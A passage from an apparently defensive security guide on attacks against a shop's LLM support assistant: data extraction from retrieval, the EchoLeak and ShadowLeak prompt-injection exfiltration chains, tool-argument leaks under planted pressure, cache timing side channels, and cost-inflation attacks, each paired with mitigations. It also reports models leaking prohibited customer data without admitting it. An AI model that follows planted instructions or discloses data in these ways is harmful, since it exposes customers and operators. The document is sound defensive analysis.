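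A stricter threshold cut the yield of nearly every attack to almost nothing, but retrieval then missed passages that honest questions needed. Qi and colleagues also tested three other defences. A language model that screened questions for signs of extraction blocked most attack queries, but not IKEA's, which resemble ordinary customer questions. A system prompt telling the model not to reveal private or raw text reduced leakage from most attacks, but again not from IKEA. Instructing the model to summarise the passages made its answers less similar to the originals under every attack. The answering models included GPT-4o and other old models, so the exact rates may have changed, but a question that looks innocent will pass a screen for suspicious questions on any model.

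How the shop stores its documents also affects the risk. Some systems break documents into short factual statements, such as which customer bought which kettle, so that the assistant can search the connections between them. Attackers got more private information per retrieved token from these statements than from whole documents, because the statements leave out the harmless text around the facts.

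### How long copying takes

Suppose each of the shop's 50,000 documents is one passage and retrieval returns five per question. An attacker needs 50,000 / 5 = 10,000 questions to copy everything if no passage repeats, and more otherwise. At the permitted ten questions a minute, 10,000 questions would take one account 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

A real attacker will be slower. With *N* passages in the store and *k* returned per question, the number of questions needed is roughly

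*N* / (*k* · *y* · *r*)

where *y* is the average yield and *r* is the share of retrieved passages that the model reproduces. With a yield of 24.5%, IKEA's figure without a defence, and a model that reproduces everything, the attacker needs about 41,000 questions, or 68 hours.

The yield also falls as copying goes on, because more of what comes back is already familiar. If every question returned five passages at random, copying a share *f* of the store would take about

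(*N* / *k*) · ln( 1 / (1 − *f*) )

questions. That comes to 23,000 for 90% of the store, or 38 hours, and 46,000 for 99%, or 77 hours. Some passages may never be among the five closest to any question the attacker thinks of.

The rate limit therefore delays copying but doesn't prevent it. Ten accounts could send the minimum of 10,000 questions in 100 minutes. A daily cap of 200 questions per account would slow this to five days, or 50 days for a single account. The shop could also count how many different passages each account has drawn on, since a customer with a broken kettle has no reason to reach 2,000 old tickets. None of these measures protects a single ticket from someone who knows roughly what it says, because one good question could be enough to retrieve it.

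### Checking permission before retrieval

The surest way to stop the model repeating a ticket to the wrong customer is never to give it the ticket. For an account *u*, retrieval should search only

{ *d* in the store : may_read(*u*, *d*) }

and pick the five closest passages from that set. The application takes *u* from the login session, and may_read is an ordinary rule in software. At the shop, everyone may read help articles, while only the customer who wrote a ticket and the support staff may read the ticket. An attacker can still copy everything their account may read, but that is now the public help pages and their own tickets.

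The application has to check permissions before it ranks passages. If it picks the five closest passages and then discards the forbidden ones, an honest customer may be left with none, and an attacker may be able to tell from the incomplete answer that close matches exist. Checking after the model has answered is worse, because the software then has to recognise other people's information in freely worded text.

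Logging in establishes who the customer is, but the shop still has to decide what that customer may read. SC Media reports that OWASP, in its 2026 list, warns of attackers in systems shared by several customers who infer things about other customers' documents even though authentication is in place.

Order lookups need the same rule. If the lookup tool accepts any order number, a customer can enter someone else's, and the document store's permissions won't prevent the disclosure. Permissions can also fail without an attack. A member of staff may paste a customer's address into a public article, or the search index may keep an old copy of a permission the shop has since withdrawn.

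The assistant will lose the useful ability to answer one customer's question from another's solved problem. Staff could turn common problems into articles that leave out personal details. A language model could do the rewriting, and Qi and colleagues tested SAGE, a system that replaces the whole document store with a rewritten version. They estimate that this would cost $217 for 112,000 medical consultations and $6,097 for 517,000 emails, and take more than ten days in either case. At those rates, rewriting the shop's 50,000 documents would cost about $100 to $600.

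SAGE was better than the summarising instruction at making answers differ from the original passages, but the average similarity in meaning was still 53.1 out of 100 on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections. A rewritten document has to keep most of its facts to stay useful, so the shop would need to remove names and addresses deliberately instead of relying on new wording to hide them.

Permission checks also help against instruction hijacking, because a planted ticket now reaches only the attacker who wrote it. Reviews still get into everyone's context, since the nightly job copies them into public articles.

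### Why "do not reveal" isn't access control

Many operators write in the system prompt that the model must not reveal the prompt or discuss other customers. The model has already read the data by then, and the instruction only makes some answers less likely, so an attacker can keep asking until the instruction fails. With access control, software decides whether someone may have the data before they get it, using facts that they can't change by rewording a request.

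According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover system prompts, tool descriptions and other hidden context. This context shouldn't contain credentials or be the only means of enforcing a permission.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a bank chatbot whose prompt states a transfer limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that an attacker who learns the limit can get around it. That would be true if the limit existed only in the prompt. If the payment software enforces it, the attacker learns only a number that the bank could safely publish. The same applies to the shop's prompt. Leaking the $200 refund limit does little harm if the refund software checks every order, though it may save a fraudster some time. A leaked API key would be serious, but the model never needs one because the software that carries out the tool call can hold it.

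The shop should therefore stop treating the system prompt as a secret. It can still tell the model not to recite the prompt, because a page of instructions doesn't help a customer who wants a refund.

### EchoLeak

Permission checks don't help when the user is allowed to read everything the assistant retrieves. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can search an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three safeguards.

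The email's instructions were worded like ordinary business text for a human reader, and Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, retrieval brought the email into the context. The instructions made Copilot put confidential details in a URL in its answer. A filter meant to remove external links recognised only one link format, and the attack used another.

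At this point the employee would still have had to click a link. The attack avoided that by using an image address, which the chat window fetched automatically. A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. That service forwarded the request to the attacker's server, with the confidential details still in the address.

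Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used for concrete data theft from a production system. However, it was a demonstration by researchers, and it had a close predecessor. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click that link, a step that EchoLeak replaced with an automatic fetch.

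### Restricting destinations

Willison calls an assistant dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The support assistant needs access to customers' orders, and the shop wants reviews in its help articles, so outside communication is the easiest of the three to restrict.

Reddy and Gujral suggest that separating outside content from trusted content in the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak, for example by marking the email with tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. The tags would probably have helped, but the model still has to interpret them as text, and a similar warning made no difference to one of the models McCauley and colleagues tested. A chat window that never loads outside images closes this route whatever the model writes.

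The shop can display answers as plain text and let its own software add links. The model would name a product or help article by its number, and the software would look up the address, so the model could not write anything into the address. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. If the shop instead allows links to a list of approved domains, it has to check what each domain does with a request. EchoLeak succeeded because one approved service forwarded requests to unapproved domains.

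Browser controls don't cover requests that come from a server. ShadowLeak, a flaw reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail and the web. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service itself, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and no victims are known.

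The support assistant has no browsing tool, but it can send email. If the email tool always sends to the signed-in customer's registered address, rather than one the model supplies, planted text can't redirect the message. If the shop later added a tool that opens web pages, the server would need to restrict it to a list of permitted sites.

### Disclosure through tool arguments

A tool can also send too much data to a legitimate recipient. Suppose the shop adds a tool that books a courier to collect a faulty kettle. The courier needs the customer's address but not their order history. The model has both in its context and could include the order history in the booking form's notes field.

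Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, define this kind of violation exactly. Let *d* be a piece of data from source *s*, *p* the purpose of the call, *r* its recipient and *f* the field the model is filling in. A violation occurs when

present(*d*, context) and generated(*d*, *f*) and not allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*)

The model could see the data and wrote it into the field, but the policy didn't permit that use. Ordinary tool permissions control only whether the model may call the courier.

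In a test published in August 2026, five DeepSeek and Claude models prepared a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income and occupation were in the context. The policy prohibited using any of these details. In most sessions, a planted memo claimed that they were required. The pressure ranged from a mild request to an order from a supposed compliance manager. The researchers ran each model once on every combination of six pressure levels and four versions of the privacy rule, for a total of 120 sessions.

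At least one prohibited value appeared in the tool arguments in 60 of the 120 sessions. Those 60 sessions leaked an average of 3.25 of the four prohibited values. Of the 30 sessions at each policy level, 20 leaked with no visible rule, 18 with a general request to minimise data and 14 with an explicit ban on the four fields. The strictest policy also tied permission to the purpose and recipient and told the model to ignore claims of authority in memos. Eight sessions still leaked under that policy, all with Claude models.

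The experiment made leaking fairly easy, because the required format had a slot for each prohibited detail. It covered only one task, with one session for each combination of model, pressure and policy, so its results can't be used to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, with five leaks in 24 sessions, but the software could read its tool arguments in only 14 of those sessions. The researchers captured the calls before anything left the computer, so no data reached a real recipient.

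Reading the model's explanations wouldn't have reliably caught the leaks. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without ever writing that they were making an exception to the policy, so the shop has to inspect the arguments.

Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that does this just before the tool runs. It takes the recipient from the tool's registration and the purpose from the current task, never from the model's account, and blocks any protected value that the policy doesn't allow in that field. In a small test with 24 prepared calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited ones and let through the three permitted ones. It detects exact values and derived values registered in advance, such as a "premium" label based on income. It would miss a description of the customer's income in the model's own words. Full provenance tracking can catch more, but it makes the system less useful, as described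 for refunds.

For a fixed task like a courier booking, the shop can avoid most of the problem by limiting what the model can enter in the form. Software fills in the name and address from the order record, the model chooses a collection time from a list, and the form has no notes field.

### Timing leaks from shared caches

Providers cache prompts to save computation. After processing a context, the provider keeps the intermediate results for a while. If another request begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses those results for the shared beginning, and the answer tends to start sooner. If two customers share a cache, one can send a guess at the other's text and learn from a fast response that the guess was right.

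*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured how long the first token took to arrive. They compared 250 such times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and concluded that the provider was caching prompts only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests.

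Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI for one of its embedding models, unrelated customers shared a cache. They informed the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes.

Separating a provider's customers isn't enough if one of them resells access. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) ran similar tests on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. All three kept accounts apart when used directly. When the tests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests from many users to providers under its own credentials, Groq reported cached text from another user's prompt every time, and Fireworks responded measurably faster. The separation returned when users supplied their own provider keys.

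Fahey also counts OpenAI as affected, though the evidence is weaker. Only 4.8% of requests there showed cached text from the other account, and his criterion for detection was more than half. But the prompts were random, so any match needs an explanation.

The shop resembles the gateway because all its customers' requests reach the provider under one account. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* states that caches are shared within an organisation, and OpenAI treats the shop as one organisation. Using a provider directly therefore doesn't separate the kettle buyer from the assistant's other users.

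The attack would still be hard to carry out at the shop. A customer can't choose how their context begins, since the system prompt and their own orders come before anything they type. To test a guess about another customer's order, they would have to reproduce the start of that customer's context exactly. They also can't reliably average out random delays by repeating a guess, because the first try may put the guess into the cache. OpenAI said when it launched the feature that it usually clears cache entries after five to ten minutes without use, which further limits the attack. An assistant that placed the customer's message directly after the system prompt would be much more exposed.

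The shop can remove the remaining risk by inserting a long random string, different for each customer, directly after the system prompt. No two customers' contexts will then match beyond that point, and the shop still gets the cache discount on the system prompt, which is the same for everyone. Fahey would prefer providers to keep a separate cache for each of an operator's users. He notes that OpenAI lets operators attach a cache key to each request, but the key only influences which server handles the request and doesn't guarantee separation.

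The shop may also keep its own cache of finished answers so that it doesn't pay for the same question twice. If the cache looks up answers by the question alone, the next customer to ask a very common question like "Where is my order?" will receive somebody else's delivery address. The lookup has to include the account unless the answer came entirely from public articles.

### Looking for copied text

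The security layer can compare each answer with text that the customer may not read, and block the answer if the two share a long run of words. This stops the most obvious copying but not paraphrase. In a test by Qi and colleagues on Vietnamese medical questions, random strings with a command to repeat the passages produced word-for-word copies, with 100% overlap with the originals. The instruction to summarise cut the overlap to 4%. IKEA's answers overlapped by only 2% even with no defence, so a filter for copied wording would have found almost nothing, although IKEA had retrieved a larger share of new passages than the random strings.

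A stricter filter could compare meanings instead of words, but it would have to determine whether a sentence about a holiday in August came from a particular ticket or from common knowledge. It would also block many legitimate answers, because two customers with the same faulty kettle describe similar problems. Neither filter would detect that the assistant had refused to discuss number 12 but not number 14.

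The comparison is still worth running once permission checks are in place. The context should then contain no other customer's tickets, so an answer that copies a sentence from one means a permission is wrong. A match on an invented record planted as a canary is clearer evidence, because no legitimate answer would contain it. The shop can block the answer, look up which passages the model received, and correct the permission before anyone copies the rest.

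## Goal four: running up cost and delay

A limit on the number of requests slows an attacker who is copying the document store, because each question returns about the same number of passages. It protects the shop's budget much less well, because one request can cost 55 times as much as another, and one that sets off a long series of tool calls can cost several hundred times as much.

### Why requests differ in cost

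At the shop's prices, one run of the model costs

(4 · *I* + 20 · (*R* + *O*)) / 1,000,000 dollars

where *I* is the number of input tokens, *O* is the length of the visible answer and *R* is the number of reasoning tokens. Reasoning tokens are the working that many models write before they answer. Providers bill them as output even when the customer never sees them, so a one-sentence answer can cost as much as a long essay.

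An attacker can also send longer inputs. Pasting 100,000 tokens of text into the chat costs the shop 40 cents before the model has written anything, and the application resends that text with every later message and every tool call. The shop's limit of ten requests a minute counts each request equally, regardless of its length.

### Expense, delay and free use

The shop's customers pay nothing per message, so an attacker can run up the shop's bill with little more effort than opening accounts.

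Other customers may suffer even if the shop can afford the bill. Providers usually limit how many tokens an operator can use per minute. Someone who requests 60,000-token answers ten times a minute is asking for 600,000 output tokens a minute, compared with 5,000 for ordinary questions at the same rate. If that exhausts the shop's allowance, other customers get errors or have to wait.

Limiting spending can make the delay worse. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack can use up an agent's fixed budget before the agent finishes its real task, while without a budget the cost keeps growing. Similarly, a monthly spending cap at the provider limits the shop's loss, but once an attacker has used it up, the assistant stops working for everyone.

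Some attackers only want free computing. They could write a script that sends their own programming questions to the support assistant, which saves them the provider's fees. Each request might cost the shop no more than a question about a kettle. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier attack, LeechHijack, in which a malicious tool covertly adds its own work to an agent's task. An attacker who wants free computing will probably leave once a limit makes the answers not worth the effort, but one who wants to hurt the shop may not. If the shop's content rules forbid unrelated questions, getting the assistant to answer one is also a jailbreak.

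### One long answer

Suppose a customer's question uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. An attacker sends a question with the same number of input tokens but gets 60,000 output tokens.

| Request | Cost of one | Cost at ten a minute for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, 500 output tokens | $0.022 | $317 |
| Attack, 60,000 output tokens | $1.212 | $17,453 |
| Attack with a cap of 2,000 output tokens | $0.052 | $749 |

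The cap cuts the attack's cost by about 96%, but $749 is still 150 times the $5 a day the shop set as its threshold for a successful attack.

Limiting how many answers an account can have in progress at once would also help. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, a 60,000-token answer takes ten minutes, so an attacker who starts ten a minute soon has about 100 in progress. Allowing only one at a time would limit the attacker to 144 answers a day, costing $175, even without an output cap. An ordinary answer takes five seconds, so few customers would reach the limit.

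Published attacks show that a short prompt can produce a much longer answer. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked eight commercial and open-weight models with 20-token prompts and black-box access. The study capped every answer at 4,096 tokens, about 200 times the length of the prompt, and found prompts that reached the cap on all eight models. Finding one such prompt took 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which cost 2 to 44 cents in the paper's examples at mid-2025 prices.

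The harm to the shop is smaller than the ratio of 200 suggests, because the shop pays for 3,000 tokens of context however little the customer types. A 4,096-token answer would cost it 9.4 cents, or 4.3 times as much as an ordinary answer.

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that read like ordinary puzzles to make models reason for as long as possible. Across ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, prompts averaging 60 tokens produced on average 17,096 output tokens, an amplification of 287 times. A version with longer prompts produced 18,759. At the shop, an answer of that length would cost 39 cents, and a day of such answers about $5,600. The $17,453 in the table is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

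An attacker may not need a special method. In the same tests, short factual questions produced 1,158 tokens on average, while mathematics competition problems produced 11,926. Copying such problems into the chat would get an attacker almost two-thirds of the way to the best result.

That also explains why filters struggle to detect these attacks. Liu and colleagues checked each prompt for unnatural text and asked GPT-4o whether it was meant to cause excessive reasoning. Together, these checks flagged 0.2% of their attacks on one open-weight model. Also inspecting the first 2,000 tokens of each answer raised the detection rate to 1.6%, but the same checks wrongly flagged 1.1% of the competition problems. The shop has an easier task because few of its customers need help with competition mathematics. A small classifier could reject unrelated questions before the expensive model runs, although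 attackers could try to overload the classifier or disguise a puzzle as a question about combining discount codes.

### Slowing down a server

Both groups also measured the effect on other users. Li and colleagues sent ten of their prompts a minute to a small model on a server with four older graphics cards. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Capping answers at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the server still slowed considerably with a cap of 256. It stayed stable only with a cap of 128 tokens, which is too short for most services.

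Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight more powerful cards that handles one request at a time. When attacks made up 10% of requests, the server completed 28.5% fewer ordinary requests per minute with an answer cap of about 4,000 tokens, and 49.8% fewer with a cap of about 32,000. With the higher cap, the attacks took up 64.3% of the computing time.

These results apply most directly to an operator that runs its own model, but the shop rents capacity from a provider with many more machines. Li and colleagues sent commercial services only a small number of queries and ran their stress tests on private servers, so they didn't show that ten requests a minute could bring down a large provider. The shop would probably hit its own token allowance first.

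### A loop of tool calls

In a tool loop, each run adds a tool result to the context and the next run reads everything again. If the context starts at *P* tokens and grows by *T* tokens per run, then *N* runs bill

*N* · *P* + *T* · *N*(*N* − 1) / 2

input tokens. Starting at 3,000 tokens and adding 2,000 each time, 50 runs bill 150,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.6 million tokens, or $10.40. The second term grows with the square of the number of runs, so 100 runs would cost $40.80.

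Cache discounts reduce the cost because only 101,000 of the 2.6 million input tokens are new. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for the repeated tokens, the 50 runs would cost about $1.40. That is still 64 times the cost of an ordinary question, excluding output.

Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of growth in September 2026. In their setting, an agent already uses a remote tool that an attacker controls. The tool returns plausible but heavily padded results and prompts the agent to call it again. The attacker needs no password and doesn't have to change the agent's task.

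They ran 243 sessions with six families of models. In the worst one, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. That ratio is high partly because the sessions began with very short prompts. Among the sessions with known prices, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, and the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. The shop's loop of 50 runs amplifies its first input much less, by 867 times, but costs three times as much as their worst session. An operator should therefore compare attacks in dollars.

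The shop runs its own three tools, so no outsider fully controls one. The attack would become a direct threat if the shop connected a tool run by a courier or supplier. Outsiders can already write some of the text that the order lookup returns, including gift messages, so the shop should limit the length of every such field.

### Accidents that cost the same

A loop can also start without an attacker. Suppose the refund software returns a temporary error and the model keeps retrying. If each attempt adds 2,000 tokens to the context, 50 attempts cost the same $10.40.

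*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 budget overruns that users of agent software reported publicly between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The full catalogue has 110 entries and also includes maintainers' admissions and requests for missing budget controls. The largest group, with 27 entries, concerns loops that keep retrying. In another case, a component meant to observe an agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in one call.

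Khan's catalogue shows that overruns recur in software from many independent developers. It can't show how common they are, because Khan searched popular public projects for reports of this kind of failure. Some developers fixed the fault within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it.

The shop's limits should therefore apply even without evidence of hostile intent. Once a limit stops the loop, staff can use the log to decide whether to suspend an account or repair the refund software. If the software was at fault, the shop shouldn't deduct the cost from the customer's allowance.

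The provider can also raise the bill. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider could secretly make answers more than ten times longer with little loss of accuracy. The paper's audit flagged 7 of 15 real services for behaviour consistent with this, though this is not proof. An output cap limits this loss too. If answers suddenly get longer when the shop has changed nothing, the shop should ask the provider why.

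### Budgets in tokens and money

The shop can enforce its $5 threshold directly by giving each account a daily budget. Before each run, the security layer calculates the most that the run could cost:

*r* = (4 · *I* + 20 · *C*) / 1,000,000

where *C* is the output cap. It allows the run only if

spent + reserved + *r* ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget, "spent" is the cost of finished runs and "reserved" is the maximum cost of runs still in progress. When a run ends, the layer replaces its reservation with the actual charge. For an ordinary question with a 2,000-token cap, the layer reserves 5.2 cents and then releases 3 cents.

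Checking the budget after each run is less reliable than estimating the cost beforehand. In Khan's tests, tools that checked afterward allowed one run too many before stopping. Tools that limited the number of steps did much worse, spending up to 1,395% of a small dollar cap, because they didn't limit what each step cost. Khan's own software refused every run that would have exceeded the cap. A four-line counter that made the same estimate in advance did equally well with a single agent, so the shop can get most of the benefit without special software.

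As with refunds, the check and the reservation have to happen as one operation. When Khan let several agents share a budget, they overspent in all 30 trials without this precaution but never with proper locking.

The layer also needs the length of the input. Khan's default estimate was deliberately cautious and reserved four to six times the actual cost. Exact counting brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each run. For the shop, the rough estimate is probably good enough, since it only ties up part of the customer's allowance for a few seconds.

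Khan warns that the output cap may not cover hidden reasoning tokens, which would make *r* too low. This may vary by provider, so the shop can test it by setting a low cap, sending a difficult question and checking the token count on the reply. Some providers also let an operator limit reasoning separately, and the shop's limit could be low because most questions about kettles need very little reasoning.

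A daily budget alone would let one faulty task use up the customer's whole allowance, so each task needs its own smaller budget. Zhang and colleagues tested four limits together: context size, context growth rate, number of tool calls and total cost. The limits stopped all 41 recorded multi-turn attacks at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. Of 25 live attacks, the limits stopped 23, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

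In the recordings, rapid growth of the context was nearly always the first sign of an attack. A rule that flags such growth wouldn't catch the shop's loop, which adds only 2,000 tokens at a time. The moderate spending limit of $0.10 would stop the loop after the fifth run, when the input has cost $0.14 rather than the full loop's $10.40. Checking before each run whether its input would push the total over the limit would block the fifth run and keep the input cost just under $0.10.

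Loop detection can stop some faults even earlier. If the model sends the same tool call with the same arguments three times and gets the same error, the application can stop and hand the conversation to staff. An attacker can avoid this by varying the calls. Repeated text is not a reliable sign of attack either. Li and colleagues found that a detector for repeated phrases only slightly delayed their server's collapse. The shop should use loop detection mainly against accidents and rely on budgets against attackers.

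When an account runs out of money, the assistant could switch to a cheaper model with its own budget. ThinkTrap worked on models of very different sizes, so the cheaper model could be attacked too. Cheaper models also attempted more unauthorised calls in Mellafe Zuvic's tests, so the shop might not give the fallback the refund tool. A web form for returns and a page showing order status would cost almost nothing and cover most of what customers need.

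### What the limits cost legitimate users

Any limit strict enough to be effective will also interrupt some legitimate work. The table combines the shop's own figures with measurements by Zhang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

| Limit | Effect on legitimate use |
|---|---|
| 2,000 output tokens per answer | Cuts off long product comparisons; a model that reasons at length may reach the cap before it answers |
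| Five tool turns in a row | Interrupted all 60 tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps |
| $0.10 per task | 13 of 24 long tasks succeeded |
| Deleting old tool results from the context | 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results succeeded |
| Pausing each answer after 1,024 tokens so that others get a turn (self-hosted models) | Long answers took considerably longer |
| $5 per account per day | Allows about 227 ordinary questions |

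The kettle refund costs about 8 cents, so a budget of $0.10 per task would leave only about 2 cents for a customer's second broken item. A budget of $0.50 would be more sensible, and ten tasks that each spent the full amount would use up the account's $5 for the day.

The shop can also release money in stages. When Zhang and colleagues started each task with $0.10 and allowed up to $0.16 as it progressed, 22 of the 24 long tasks succeeded instead of 13, while the average cost rose only from $0.099 to $0.113. Because a model or tool could falsely report progress, the software released more money only after independently confirming that the agent had reached a milestone. At the shop, a milestone might be a completed refund in the order database. The test used a single model and no attackers, so it shows how much staged release can help the shop complete tasks, but not how an attacker might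 exploit the milestones.

Summarising old tool results is another way to save money without ending the task. In tests with two providers, keeping the full results cost 21 to 36% more on average than summarising or deleting them. Where the task depended on earlier results, the agents succeeded in 10 and 11 of 12 cases with summaries, compared with 2 of 12 after deletion. Ordinary software wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model calls.

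### Getting round the limits with more accounts

A budget of $5 per account limits ten accounts to $50 a day, or $1,500 over a 30-day month. If the shop's monthly budget with the provider is *M* and each account can spend *B* a day, an attacker can exhaust it with

*M* / (30 · *B*)

accounts. With a monthly budget of $10,000, that is 67 accounts. An attacker who wanted to spend the full $17,453 in one day would need about 3,500.

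The shop can make this harder by giving new accounts a smaller daily allowance. An account that has never bought anything might get 25 cents a day, enough for 11 ordinary questions. An attacker would then need 1,334 such accounts to use up the monthly budget, and buying something with each account to raise its allowance would cost money. However, some people with many questions before their first purchase would use up their allowance.

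The shop also needs a limit on total spending per hour, so that a large group of accounts can't use up a month's budget overnight. But if all accounts shared one hourly budget, attackers could exhaust it and shut out everyone else. The shop could reserve most of it for customers with a purchase history. Li and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the scheduler that makes long answers take turns. The scheduler kept the server running against one attacker, but they warn that several attackers at once would still leave ordinary users waiting. The spending cap at the provider, which the shop already needs against stolen API keys, is the final limit.

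Planted text gets around per-account budgets, because a review containing an instruction to solve a long puzzle would use up the allowances of whichever customers retrieved it. Liu and colleagues included an earlier attack of this type in their comparison. It produced about 7,900 output tokens on average, though the results varied greatly between models. If a planted review affected 1,000 answers a day and each reached 60,000 output tokens, the shop would pay $1,212 a day for those answers instead of $22. With the 2,000-token cap, it would pay $52.

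Such an attack can work without any single account exceeding its budget, so the shop should also add up costs by retrieved passage. If the same review appears in most of the expensive answers, staff can remove it from the document store.

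## Ranking the goals and fitting the defences together

The shop can't build every defence at once, so it has to decide which of the attacker's goals to defend against first. Risk managers usually multiply the probability of a loss by its size. With a language model, the size is much easier to estimate than the probability. The shop knows its own refund limits, but nobody knows how often someone will plant an instruction in a kettle review, and attackers who fail can try again. It therefore makes sense to rank the goals by the largest loss that one successful method allows, and to use probability only to choose between losses of similar size.

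### The largest loss from one success

Suppose an attacker finds a wording that reliably triggers a wrongful refund. They can reuse it until the shop notices. If *L* is the most one refund can pay and *n* is the number of refunds before the shop stops them, the largest loss is

*n* · *L*

If the assistant can refund up to $200 at a time and an alarm goes off only after 100 refunds, the loss could reach $20,000. If the assistant could refund at most $50, staff handled larger refunds, and the alarm went off after ten, the loss would be at most $500. That is a 40-fold reduction, even though the attack is just as likely to work. A classifier would have to stop 97.5% of attacks to reduce the expected loss as much, and the attacker could then search for a wording it misses.

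With the lower limits, staff have to handle 100 refunds a day if a fifth of the shop's 500 daily refunds exceed $50. The shop makes ten legitimate refunds about every half hour, so the alarm has to count refunds that have something suspicious in common, such as the same retrieved passage or a batch of new accounts, rather than all refunds. It also has to suspend the refund tool automatically, because ten accounts could request 100 refunds in a minute, before anyone had read a warning email.

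For data disclosure, the largest possible loss depends on how many records the model can reach. If the order lookup takes the account from the login session, an attacker who completely controls the model in one conversation gets one customer's record. If the lookup accepts any order number, the same attacker can get every customer's record. Suppose the shop has 20,000 customers and would spend $5 per affected customer on investigation and notification. The loss is then $5 in the first case and $100,000 in the second. These figures leave out the harm to customers, which could be severe even for one person, such as someone hiding from a former partner.

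The provider's spending cap limits the bill from a cost attack. In the earlier example the cap was $10,000 a month, and reaching it would also take the assistant offline until the cap reset. Losses from jailbreaks are the hardest to estimate. Most forbidden answers would cost the shop little, but in the worst case the provider closes the shop's account and the assistant stays offline until the shop finds another provider.

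If the lookup tool is unrestricted, disclosure ranks first, followed by hijacking, cost and jailbreak. The losses from hijacking ($20,000) and cost ($10,000) are close enough that probability could change their order. An attacker can run up costs just by asking difficult questions, so the shop might reasonably deal with cost before refunds. Once the shop has restricted the lookup and lowered the refund limits, cost is the largest remaining loss in dollars, and the next job is to limit hourly spending.

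When the shop ranks goals by their worst case, it can count only losses that the model's access makes possible. Otherwise the ranking could depend on how imaginative the person doing it is, since almost any system has some imaginable catastrophe. For example, if the assistant can't change prices, the shop can leave out the loss from it selling everything for a dollar.

### A chatbot with no tools or private data

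The order is different for a museum's public chatbot that requires no login. It uses the museum's published pages to answer questions and can't call tools. Hijacking can't move money, and disclosure can reveal little more than the system prompt, which should contain no secrets.

If the museum has set a spending cap, jailbreak ranks first, because an abusive answer under the museum's name may be the worst remaining outcome. Without a cap, cost-based denial of service ranks first, because the bill has no upper limit and visitors have no accounts to which the museum could attach a budget. Hijacking would matter again if outsiders could edit any of the pages, because planted text could send visitors to a fake ticket site.

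### How OWASP ranked the risks

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) ranks risks across LLM applications in general. Practitioners' votes decided the earlier editions. In this edition, votes counted for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI-related harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for its classifiers to sort, as the security company ReversingLabs reports.

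SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the risks. The last column relates each one to the shop's threat model.

| Rank | Risk | Place in the shop's threat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | A technique that serves all four goals |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Data disclosure |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Instruction hijacking |
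| 4 | Supply chain | A separate kind of access |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Planted documents; otherwise the provider's problem |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Cost-based denial of service |
| 7 | Misinformation | A quality problem, unless an attacker planted it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Data disclosure |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Mostly data disclosure through retrieval |
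| 10 | Improper output handling | A weakness where answers leave the system |

Jailbreak has no entry of its own. Infosecurity Magazine lists harmful content among the possible results of prompt injection.

The weights made it hard for incidents to change first place. As a simplified model, let *V* be a risk's score from the voters and *D* its score from the incident data, each from 0 to 10:

score = 0.75 · *V* + 0.25 · *D*

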